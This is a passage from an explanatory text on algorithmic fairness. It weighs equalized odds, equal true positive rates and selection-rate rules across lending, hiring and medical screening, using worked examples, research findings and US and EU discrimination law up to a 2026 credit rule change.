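Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to a disadvantaged group's average credit score after one round of lending. In their model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. The change in a group's average score is therefore

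sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score) × (share of them approved) × (expected change for a borrower with that score).

Liu and colleagues call the result improvement if the total is positive, stagnation if it is zero, and decline, or active harm, if it is negative. A policy causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would under the lender's most profitable policy, even if the group's average rises.

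The outcome curve plots this total against the group's selection rate. A lender approves the safest applicants first, so the curve usually rises at the start. It peaks when the next borrower's expected change in score is no longer positive. Further loans lower the total, and eventually the group as a whole is worse off than if nobody had borrowed.

Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulation that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a borrower gains on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In the loan example, borrowers in the 90% band have an expected gain of 52.5 points, and those in the 50% band have an expected loss of 37.5. L's average score rises the most, by 2.6 points, when the lender approves 5% of the group, which is the whole top band. At a selection rate of 12%, the average gain is back to zero. Under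 equalized odds, the lender approves 40.4% of L, and the group's average falls by 10.7 points.

That average combines 444 people who gain 75 points with 364 who lose 150. It also depends heavily on the assumed penalty. If borrowers lost 50 points for a default instead of 150, equalized odds would raise L's average by 7.6 points, compared with 3.1 under the strict cutoff.

Liu and colleagues' main results assume that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible when a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest, because such a bank lends cautiously. Under this assumption, a lender that simply maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score. But the lender that loses only 0.8 on a default doesn't fit the assumption. With one cutoff, it approves all of L's middle band and lowers L's average by 12.4 points, so equalized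 odds slightly reduces the harm.

Equal TPRs or equal selection rates can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, depending partly on the groups' sizes. Suppose the lender that loses 1.5 on a default has to equalize only the TPRs. Lowering H's TPR by one percentage point costs it 10, while raising L's by one point costs it 3, so it keeps H's at 63.75% and raises L's to match. L's average score then falls by 8.3 points. If L were more than three and a third times the size of H, the lender would instead cut H's TPR to 15%, and L would get no extra loans. Over-lending is therefore a danger mainly for small groups, because a lender can accept losses on them to protect its profits from everyone else.

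Liu and colleagues found no general ranking of equal selection rates and equal TPRs. Equal selection rates can cause decline in L at group sizes where equal TPRs cause improvement, if L's scores have the same distribution as H's but shifted downwards, repayment rises linearly with the score, and approving everyone above L's average would help L. But equal TPRs can also reduce lending to L when a single cutoff for both groups would select a smaller share of L than of H yet give L the higher TPR. This is possible if scores vary widely within L. Camp's theorem rules it out wherever its assumptions hold.

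Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the same FICO credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, limited to black and white people, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population. The scores and default rates are real, but the 75-point gain and the 150-point loss are assumptions.

| | Default costs the bank 4 times what a repaid loan earns | Default costs 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | No decline | No decline |
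| Equal TPRs | No decline, and about the same change as maximum profit | No decline |
| Equal selection rates | Black people's average score falls | No decline |

The simulation is therefore evidence against equal selection rates at one cost ratio, but not against equal TPRs, and it didn't test equal FPRs. The loan example has a worse result because its bands leave a wide gap in risk between safe applicants and those with an even chance of defaulting. A lender using real scores can extend approvals gradually.

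Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules can also help more when a bank underestimates L's scores, because the bank then lends too little to L. If regulators could predict how loans affect borrowers, Liu and colleagues would rather choose L's approvals directly, to raise L's average score as much as possible for a given loss of profit. In the loan example, the strict cutoff already does this, at least with the 150-point penalty.

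### Lending for more than one round

Looking at a single round of lending leaves out borrowers who return for another loan. Suppose borrowers in the 50% band move to the 90% band after repaying a first loan. For the lender that loses 1.5 on a default, the first loan costs 0.25 on average. Half of these borrowers repay and take a second loan, which earns the lender 0.75 on average. The lender refuses the other half from then on. Over both rounds, the lender earns an average of 0.125 per borrower. A lender that expected this would approve the middle band in both groups without any fairness rule, unless it feared that a competitor would make the second loan.

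Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, proved a more general version. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average today. If repaying makes the applicant a safer borrower, the lender can gain later from the approval, so a cutoff slightly below break-even can reduce its later losses.

They tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the FICO data, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earned. The lender's most profitable cutoff for black applicants was a score of about 655. But it did better in the second round if its first-round cutoff had been about 620 when repayment added 37.5 points to a borrower's score, 580 when it added 75, and 550 when it added 150. This comparison counts only the second round, leaving out the lender's first-round losses from lending that far below break-even.

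The gains came from a rule that reduced refusals in the worse-off group without raising them in the other. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead had the lender narrow the gap in refusal rates, the lender also raised the cutoff for white applicants, and it later lost the least when it gave fairness no weight. Equalized odds may also require a lender to refuse people in H who would have been profitable.

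Their simulations show that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In an extreme case where repayment never raised scores and defaults lowered them by 150 points, lending more to black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because many of the new borrowers defaulted and the lender was then right to refuse them.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) measures fairness by the gap between the groups' average scores after lending. Narrowing this gap in one round can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the lender may give up little profit if it lends to applicants whose loans lose money on average but who are likely enough to repay that their expected scores rise.

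If credit scores change by the number of points Liu and colleagues use, and a lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, these investment candidates have between a 67% and an 86% chance of repaying. Nobody in the loan example is in that range. Jabbari and Wang would class L's middle band as unprofitable and degrading, because lending to someone in it has a negative expected effect on both lender and borrower.

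Researchers mostly study long-run effects through simulation. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which also simulates changes in wealth and in the number of applicants, explains that existing credit datasets record outcomes under one fixed acceptance rule. It also argues that testing rules that a lender expects to harm a protected group would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. In the simulated lending market of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, methods based on static fairness criteria failed to achieve fairness over time. How far this result applies to a real market depends on whether the simulated borrowers behave like real ones.

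### Incentives to become creditworthy

A lending rule may also change what people do before they apply. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied this problem in a model of jobs. Workers first decide whether to qualify for a better job, for example by working hard at school. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and choose whom to give the job. Qualifying is worthwhile for a worker if

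cost of qualifying < value of the better job × (TPR − FPR).

Here the TPR is a qualified worker's chance of getting the job and the FPR is an unqualified worker's chance, so TPR minus FPR is how much qualifying raises a worker's chance.

If employers believe that few members of a group are qualified, they demand a higher test score from that group. Its qualified members then have less chance of getting the job, so fewer members find it worthwhile to qualify, and the employers' belief becomes correct. This can happen even if the two groups started with the same costs and abilities.

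Coate and Loury then required employers in their model to give the better job to the same share of each group. In some circumstances this eliminates employers' negative belief about one group, because more of its members qualify when they have a better chance of getting the job. In others, employers keep the belief and comply by lowering the standard for that group so far that its members expect to get the job even if they are unqualified. Fewer of them then qualify, and the difference between the groups can grow.

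The loan example can produce either effect. The table assumes that a person who becomes able to repay is as likely to get a loan as other repayers in their group.

| Rule | Gain in H from being able to repay (TPR − FPR) | Gain in L |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the top band | 53 points | 14 points |
| Equalized odds at 74% and 26% | 48 points | 48 points |
| Approve the top two bands | 36 points | 52 points |
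| Approve H's top two bands and the same share of L | 36 points | 17 points |

Moving from the strict cutoff to equalized odds more than triples the incentive in L. But if the lender approves the top two bands in H, which make up 82.5% of the group, and must approve the same share of L, it has to approve most of L's bottom band. Being able to repay then makes much less difference to the chances of approval for an applicant in L.

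Coate and Loury's pessimistic result is for a mandate that equalizes selection rates, and it doesn't carry over to equal error rates. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their members gain equally from qualifying. In the model, groups that find it equally hard to qualify would then do so at the same rate, and employers would stop believing that one group is less qualified. This is a good argument for equalized odds where base rates differ because people have responded to low expectations. It is weaker where people default because they lose their jobs or fall ill, or where applicants don't know how the lender's error rates differ between groups.

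Coate and Loury thought that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than requiring employers to promote them. Laboratory evidence suggests that subsidies to employers can also change hiring. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, paid firms in an experimental labour market to hire workers from a group they had discriminated against, which practically eliminated the discrimination. Coate and Loury asked the harder question of whether such gains last after the policy ends.

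### Borrowers near real cutoffs

Some lenders apply a strict cutoff to a score, so researchers can compare applicants just above it with applicants just below. These applicants are nearly alike apart from the loan, so later differences between them are probably effects of the loan. Unlike the simulations, these studies use data on actual borrowers.

Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues (2013), in *How Much does Credit Matter for Small Business Success*, studied US startups whose loan applications went through an automated algorithm. Startups that got a fairly small loan were much more likely to survive, earned higher revenues and created more jobs. In a study co-written by Fringuellotti of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, approval of a business loan application raised the applicant's income by more than 10% five years later. Most of the effect came from poor applicants, especially those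 who had trouble getting credit elsewhere. Among poor applicants, the effect was larger for groups with relatively limited access to credit, such as women and owners of firms in low-income regions.

A loan can also make it easier to get the next one. In *Does Formal Credit Lead to More Financial Inclusion or Distress?*, Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used a strict scoring rule to decide who got a new loan. For applicants who barely qualified, credit bureau enquiries about them rose sharply and stayed higher, particularly enquiries from formal lenders. Enquiries show that people were seeking or being considered for more credit, which could be a sign of opportunity or mounting debt.

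The most direct evidence comes from a lender that approved some marginal applicants at random. *Expanding Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts* found that the extra loans raised incomes and reduced hunger, with some evidence that they were profitable. The researchers also followed the applicants' credit reports for two years. *Simulating Eutopia*'s ethical objection is weaker here because the experiment gave people loans they had asked for.

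These results support lending to people just below a cutoff, but equalized odds in the loan example means lending to much riskier people. The Paraguayan bank's cutoff was a predicted default rate of about 20%, and 6% to 7% of the American mortgage borrowers who barely qualified in Blattner and Nelson's study fell behind on a debt. L's middle band has a default rate of 50%. We can infer little about people with an even chance of repaying from the average benefit to people with an 80% or 93% chance.

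García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, studied underwriting software from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders. Denials jump by 7.5 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reach half of their income. García and Garriga estimate that this threshold diverts 40,000 households a year into more expensive financing. Liu and colleagues may therefore understate the benefit of an approval, because they assume that refusal leaves people as they were.

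Smaller loans don't necessarily protect borrowers either. Skiba, Blasinsky and Anders found in *Regulation on the Margins* that limiting the size of online payday loans in the United States increased borrowers' later debts, although studies of places with higher limits had found otherwise. If a lender starts applicants it is unsure about on very small loans, they might borrow the rest from another lender.

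If poor applicants gain most from a loan, refusing them also does the most harm. In *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, Ramnarayan (2018) argues that equal TPRs are not enough, because the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramnarayan argues that a lender should instead weight each wrongful refusal by its effect on the applicant and equalize the average harm across groups.

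Suppose a wrongful refusal did twice as much harm in L as in H. With H's TPR at 74%, the lender could refuse only 13% of L's repayers, instead of 26%. To do that, it would need to approve L's whole middle band and 320 people from the bottom band, of whom 288 would default. If a default also hurts poorer borrowers more, many of these loans would harm the people they were meant to help. Ramnarayan notes that the same method can also weight false positives if there is a good estimate of how much harm each mistake does.

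## Screening for jobs and for disease

An employer with a fixed number of jobs can hire more people from L only by hiring fewer from H, whereas a lender can approve more people in L without refusing anyone in H. Medical screening also differs from lending, because a flag for a possible disease leads to more tests or treatment, which help people who are ill but burden people who are healthy. The over-represented group may therefore be worse off.

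### Fair shares of a fixed number of places

Employment and admissions tests came under scrutiny after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the later attempts to define a fair test. In 1966, Robert Guion wrote that discrimination is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. His definition supports a single cutoff on the predicted chance of success.

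In 1971, Thorndike argued that we should judge how an institution uses a test, not just the scores. He proposed that each group's share of the places should equal its share of the people who could succeed. In *Bias in Selection* (a 1972 report that became a journal article in 1973), Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole called this the equal opportunity model. Hardt and colleagues proposed the same rule in 2016 under the name equal opportunity.

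Suppose the 4,000 people in the loan example apply for 950 jobs, and the score predicts whether they would do the job well. The table shows the largest number of good hires the employer can make under each rule.

| Rule | Jobs for H | Jobs for L | TPR in H | TPR in L | Good hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 850 | 100 | 63.8% | 15% | 855 |
| Thorndike's rule | 633 | 317 | 47.5% | 33.1% | 768 |
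| Equal TPRs | 542 | 408 | 40.7% | 40.7% | 732 |
| Equalized odds | 559 | 391 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 706 |

Thorndike's rule selects the same number of people per person who could succeed in each group (the equivalent of approvals per repayer in the lending example). L has a third of the people who could do the job, so the rule gives it a third of the jobs. Any larger share would over-represent L. Equalized odds always gives L a larger share if there are any false positives, and here it gives L 41% of the jobs.

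Thorndike's rule doesn't give qualified people in L the same chance as those in H. The number selected per qualified person equals the TPR divided by the PPV, so the rule allows L a lower TPR if its PPV is lower in the same proportion. In the example, the TPR is 33% in L and 47.5% in H, and the PPV is 63% in L and 90% in H. Qualified applicants in L can still complain that they are less likely to be selected, and the employer that a smaller share of its hires from L are qualified. In 1971, Richard Darlington showed that Thorndike's rule is a compromise between two other definitions of fairness, and warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

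Equalizing the TPRs moves 308 jobs from H to L. About 277 of the people in H who lose jobs would have done them well, compared with 154 of the people in L who replace them. Equalized odds is even more awkward, because to match the FPRs the employer has to hire 82 people from H's middle band while turning away 373 from its top band. So an employer that has a fixed number of jobs and wants to treat qualified people equally has a strong reason to equalize only the TPRs.

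### What the displaced applicants lose

The loss is large in this example because each reassigned job goes from someone with a 90% chance of doing it well to someone with a 50% chance. With a finer score, the people who gain jobs and the people who lose them can have much more similar chances of doing the job well.

Cole imagined 400 applicants from group H and 100 from group L for 100 places. Half of H and 31% of L could succeed, and the same test score predicted the same performance in both groups. A single cutoff for both groups selects 4.5% of L, Thorndike's rule selects 13.3%, and equal true positive rates select 16.4%. Because L has 100 applicants and there are 100 places, these percentages are also L's shares of the places. L makes up 13.4% of the applicants who could succeed.

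Equalizing TPRs gives L about 12 more places than using one cutoff. Under Cole's assumptions, about eight of the 12 people displaced from H would have succeeded, as would about seven of the 12 who replace them. The institution therefore loses only about one successful person out of 76. This small loss weakens its case for refusing the change on grounds of performance, but does not make the loss any smaller for the eight displaced people who would have succeeded.

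Cole also considered a test that predicts poorly for L. In one case, applying a single cutoff on the chance of success means selecting nobody from L, although 15.9% of the group could succeed. Requiring equal TPRs would mean selecting 17% of L, and the success rate among everyone selected would fall from 81% to 75%. Cole thought this was reasonable because the institution chose the test and can look for a better one. Hardt and colleagues later made a similar argument about who should bear the burden of uncertainty.

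### Petersen and Novick's objection

A rule for fair selection should presumably also be fair when we apply it to rejections. In 1976, Petersen and Novick showed that Thorndike's rule usually fails this test. Under the rule, a group's share of the jobs should match its share of the people who could succeed. Applied to rejections, the same rule requires a group's share of the rejections to match its share of the people who would fail. When base rates differ, both conditions can hold only if each group's selection rate equals its base rate.

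In the example, 1,800 people could do the job but there are only 950 jobs, so Thorndike's rule can't hold for both selections and rejections. L has 1,400 of the 2,200 people who would do the job badly, or 64%. Giving L the same share of the 3,050 rejections would leave it with 59 jobs, compared with 317 when the rule is applied to selections. The rule doesn't specify which version the employer should use.

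Applied to rejections, Cole's rule requires that people who would fail have the same chance of rejection in both groups. Together with equal TPRs, this is equalized odds. Petersen and Novick rejected that combination, claiming that it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this claim was mistaken. The lender that equalized both error rates in the loan example is a counterexample.

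Petersen and Novick's broader criticism is unaffected by the mistake. They argued that rules requiring parity between groups can permit the discrimination the rules are supposed to correct, and that institutions should instead maximize expected utility, including the social value of reducing disadvantage. An employer would have to state how much it values an extra hire from L. In the example, moving from one cutoff to equal TPRs gives L 308 more jobs and reduces the number of good hires by 123, or 0.4 per job. The employer could compare that loss with the value of the change, although Petersen and Novick's approach doesn't specify what the value should be.

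Research on mathematical definitions of fair testing largely stopped soon afterwards. Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair, and Smola and Smola describe the debate as still unresolved.

### Testing AI résumé screeners

Employers now use AI to screen résumés, but few studies measure its error rates against how well people do the job. Like a lender, an employer sees outcomes only for the people it selects.

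A common alternative is to change only the name on a résumé and check whether the tool's score changes. This can reveal that a tool treats equally good résumés differently because of race or sex. But it can't measure the TPR, because it doesn't show which applicants could do the job or how often good applicants from each group have strong résumés. A tool that ignored names would pass, even if it selected 64% of the qualified people in H and 15% of those in L.

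An employer that equalized the TPRs with separate cutoffs would fail the name test. An applicant with a middle-band résumé would have a chance of a job if their name suggested group L, but none if it suggested group H. So passing the name test is evidence that an employer treats applicants with the same score equally, not that its error rates are equal. Auditors could use recruiters' ratings in place of job performance, but this would measure how often the tool agrees with recruiters, who may be biased themselves.

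### When a disease flag is a burden

Now suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people in each group for a disease that affects 2% of H and 1% of L. The test flags 90% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. Doctors call the TPR the sensitivity.

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Cases found | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 490 | 495 |
| All flags | 670 | 585 |
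| PPV | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| False alarms per case found | 2.7 | 5.5 |

L has a third of the cases but 46.6% of the flags. In lending, this over-representation gives L extra loans, but in screening it means more false alarms for each case the clinic finds. Healthy people in L are no more likely to be flagged than healthy people in H, since the chance is 5% in both groups. The disadvantage falls on L as a group, which has about as many false alarms as H but half as many cases found.

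Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit, a standard measure in medical prediction, counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their harm relative to the benefit of finding a case. If *c* is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile, finding one case is worth (1 − *c*)/*c* false alarms. That is four false alarms at a cutoff of 20% and about 12 at a cutoff of 7.5%.

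If finding one case is worth 12 false alarms, the net benefit of screening is equivalent to finding about 140 cases in H and 50 in L. If it is worth only four, the figures are about 58 in H and −34 in L, so screening would do more harm than good in L even though the error rates are the same in both groups. The harm may come from a cutoff that flags people too readily rather than from the equal error rates, and a stricter cutoff for everyone could help both groups.

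Suppose the test measures a substance in the blood, and its readings are normally distributed with the same spread among ill and healthy people. The current cutoff is best for H if finding a case is worth about 29 false alarms. People in H with a reading at that cutoff have a 3.4% chance of having the disease. People in L with the same reading have a lower chance, so the clinic would need a higher cutoff in L to flag people at the same risk. It would then find 85 cases in L instead of 90 and cause 294 false alarms instead of 495. The net gain is worth about two cases, so equal error rates leave L only slightly worse off here.

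In this example, a single cutoff on the blood reading equalizes the error rates, while a single cutoff on risk corresponds to a different reading in each group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed six ways in which groups can differ. A model that ignores group membership is guaranteed equal error rates in only one of them, where the disease is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both.

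Many risk scores use causes of disease instead, such as age or blood pressure. If people with the same risk factors have the same risk in every group, but the risk factors are more common in one group, even the best score generally gives unequal error rates, as in the loan example. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether differences in the groups' risk factors or scores explain a gap in performance before calling it a fault in the model. To check, an auditor reweights the whole population so that, for example, its risk factors match those of one group, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group.

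In a test of the method on US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. However, a model that fits the data badly can pass the same check as a good one, so an explained gap doesn't prove that the model is good enough.

### Heart disease and statins

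Some of the clearest evidence on equalized odds in medicine comes from predictions of heart attacks and strokes, which doctors use to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) gave a reason to want this: people with the same eventual outcome should expect the same benefit from the model, whatever their group.

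In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such models help patients. They used US insurance records of about 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. The models predicted whether each person would have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary heart disease, within ten years. The estimated rate of these events was 13.6% among Black patients, 11.0% among white patients and 8.3% among Asian patients.

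The researchers first trained a standard model on everyone. They then trained other models with a penalty for violating equalized odds, using five penalty strengths. They calculated the net benefit of prescribing statins at two cutoffs from clinical guidelines, 7.5% and 20%. They assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5%.

Under the standard model, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with the disease rates. A strong penalty made the error rates nearly equal by pushing everyone's predicted risk towards the average. The model then overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and its net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Adjusting the cutoffs to correct for the wrong predictions recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

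A weak penalty for unequal error rates did little harm and even improved calibration, because the standard model had slightly overestimated risk. But once Pfohl and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than the standard model. They concluded that assessments based on equalized odds are likely to mislead in healthcare, and that developers should aim for models that are calibrated and predict well in each group.

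The result depends on the data and on the assumed effect of statins. The ten-year outcome was unknown for about 82% of patients, for example because they left the insurer or started taking statins. The researchers compensated by giving more weight to similar patients whose outcomes they knew. They also assumed that records were equally accurate for every group and that doctors could prescribe statins to everyone above the cutoff.

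Other researchers still try to equalize error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, adjusted cutoffs for 16 diseases and reduced its measure of the gap between groups in all 48 runs. For sepsis, the gap fell from 0.443 to 0.157. Improving calibration alone sometimes widened the gap. Developers can narrow the gap by adjusting cutoffs, but that doesn't establish that patients are better off, which is the question net benefit addresses.

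### When unequal false positive rates are acceptable

Unequal FPRs are easier to defend in medicine than in criminal justice because in medicine the person who bears the burden may also benefit. Someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack can reasonably want a statin, even knowing that the heart attack will probably never happen. If many people in their group have similar risks, the group will have a high FPR, but refusing them the drug to lower the FPR wouldn't help them. A defendant jailed on a 10% risk gets no comparable benefit, because jail mainly protects other people.

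This defence requires accurate predictions in each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women in which a model is calibrated overall but not for each sex. Ten men with a score of 80% have a true risk of 40%, and ten women with a score of 20% have a true risk of 60%. If the cutoff is 50%, the doctor treats these men and not these women, although only the women's true risk is above the cutoff.

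Leaving out group membership can cause the same problem. *Designing equitable algorithms* estimates that removing race and ethnicity from a diabetes model would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened even though they would be expected to benefit. About 9% of white patients would be screened even though the expected costs outweigh the benefits.

But using race to improve predictions can do harm when the predictions lead to worse care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes an American tool that predicted whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance, and so steered more of them towards surgery. The tool's developers removed race as an input in 2021. Even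 a calibrated score would be a poor guide if doctors could improve the women's chances by dealing with the causes.

The defence is also weaker when a false alarm leads to something painful or dangerous, or when one group's illnesses often go undiagnosed. Missed diagnoses make the records understate the group's risk, and an apparently low FPR may come from a model that misses people who need care. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing between equal sensitivity and equalized odds as a policy decision, because the trade-offs differ between critical-care triage and screening.

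A clinic can also run out of follow-up places. Suppose it can follow up only 585 of the 1,255 people flagged in the disease example, and knows only that they were flagged and which group they belong to. If it gave all the places to people from H, it would find about 157 cases, but none in L. If it chose people by lottery, ill people in both groups would have the same chance of being found, but it would find only about 126 cases.

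*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests finding the cutoffs that give the best compromises between total benefit and the benefit to the group that gains least. A clinic could then see how many cases it would miss in H for each extra case it found in L. Pfohl and colleagues accept that their own approach doesn't settle such conflicts, since one risk cutoff can leave some groups with more unmet need than others. They want the people affected to help decide.

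## What the law lets lenders and employers do

A lender that wants equal error rates also needs a legal way to get them. US discrimination law recognizes two kinds of complaint. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason. European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination.

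Equalized odds usually involves disparate treatment, because the lender needs group-specific cutoffs or lotteries. In the loan example, the lender approves 88.5% of L's middle band and only 30.75% of H's. If H and L are racial groups, an applicant from H's middle band has worse odds than one from L's because of race. A lottery that gave everyone in the band the same odds would not have this problem. A single cutoff also avoids it but can lead to a complaint of disparate impact, since the strict cutoff approves 42.5% of H and 5% of L.

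Reich and Vijaykumar's scores for a single cutoff probably don't get around this, because the designer has to use group membership to assign them.

The table gives the position in December 2026 for groups defined by race or sex.

| | Separate cutoffs | One cutoff with unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| US employment tests | Illegal | Illegal unless the employer can justify it |
| US mortgages | Illegal | Illegal unless the lender can justify it |
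| Other US credit | Illegal | Legal under the federal regulation, but not in every state |
| EU jobs and credit | Illegal, with narrow exceptions | Illegal unless the employer or lender can justify it |

Reich's survey compared people by education, which isn't a protected characteristic under US credit law. A lender could therefore set separate cutoffs for people with and without higher education, provided it wasn't using education as a stand-in for race.

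### Job tests and the four-fifths guideline

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported some aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group, so two people from different groups with the same reported score could have different raw scores. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban rules out the separate cutoffs that an employer would need to give qualified people in H and L the same chance of a job.

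The Act doesn't define an employment test, so an employer might argue that a résumé screener isn't one. The general ban on disparate treatment at work would still apply, although the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans.

The 1991 Act also put disparate impact into the employment statute. The Supreme Court had recognized it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* An employer whose test has unequal effects must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, applicants can win if it refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose as the test with less unequal effects.

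In 1978, US agencies adopted a rough guideline that a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Courts have since questioned the four-fifths figure as arbitrary. The table applies the guideline to the loan example as if the loans were jobs.

| Rule | H's selection rate | L's selection rate | Ratio | L's share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
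| Strict cutoff | 42.5% | 5% | 0.12 | 10.5% |
| Lenient cutoff | 82.5% | 45% | 0.55 | 35.3% |
| Equalized odds | 54.8% | 40.4% | 0.74 | 42.4% |
| Perfect prediction | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 33.3% |

Equalized odds gives L more than a third of the selections, though L has only a third of the qualified people. Even so, L's selection rate is less than 0.8 times H's. To reach 0.8 without changing H's selections, the employer would have to select 69 more people from L's middle band. That would raise L's TPR to about 80% and its FPR to 28%, both higher than H's.

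Perfect predictions would do even worse under the guideline, because it ignores base rates. An employer with equal error rates and these base rates can pass only if its FPR is at least 47% of its TPR. It could pass by relaxing its standards until the TPR was 85% and the FPR 43%, but better predictions would push the ratio of selection rates back towards 0.5. Bargh and colleagues find that many other legal frameworks also rely on selection rates. The guideline makes more sense as a reason to ask for a justification than as a definition of fairness.

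### Lending after the 2026 rule change

The main US law on lending discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation B.

Regulation B lets a credit score use age if it doesn't count old age against an applicant, but the score can't use any other protected characteristic. This also limits lenders that use one cutoff, because a score that included sex might be more accurate. The rule also limits which data lenders can use to improve a score. Reich's richer set of answers included people's use of social programmes, and a lender can't mark applicants down for receiving public assistance.

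From 1977, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender could use a practice with unequal effects only if it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means couldn't reasonably meet as well. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the effects test and added a sentence stating that it doesn't apply under the Act. A neutral criterion is now illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

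The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic refers to motive. It contrasts this wording with the employment statute, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

Opponents reply that Congress expanded the credit statute in 1976, five years after *Griggs*, and that a Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying it. They add that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section did not cover disparate impact. Appeals courts have not settled whether the credit statute does. According to the CFPB, two assumed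 that it does without deciding the point, and two others accepted that it does without analysing the text.

The CFPB also worries that lenders will consider race to avoid unequal results. A lender that used separate cutoffs for each racial group to equalize error rates would be doing this. But the effects test never required equal error rates or equal selection rates. A lender could defend a single cutoff on an accurate score by showing that no alternative with less unequal results would work as well.

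Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first include two fair-housing and community groups, a statistical consultancy and a software developer (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Their complaint accuses the CFPB of overturning fifty years of consistent interpretation (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair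 Lending Protections*, 2026).

### Loans reserved for one group

Until July 2026, a bank could use a special-purpose credit programme to lend openly to people in L whom it would have refused in H. The programme could be limited to members of a group who probably wouldn't otherwise get credit, or would get it on worse terms. A bank with the strict cutoff could have used one to approve L's middle band.

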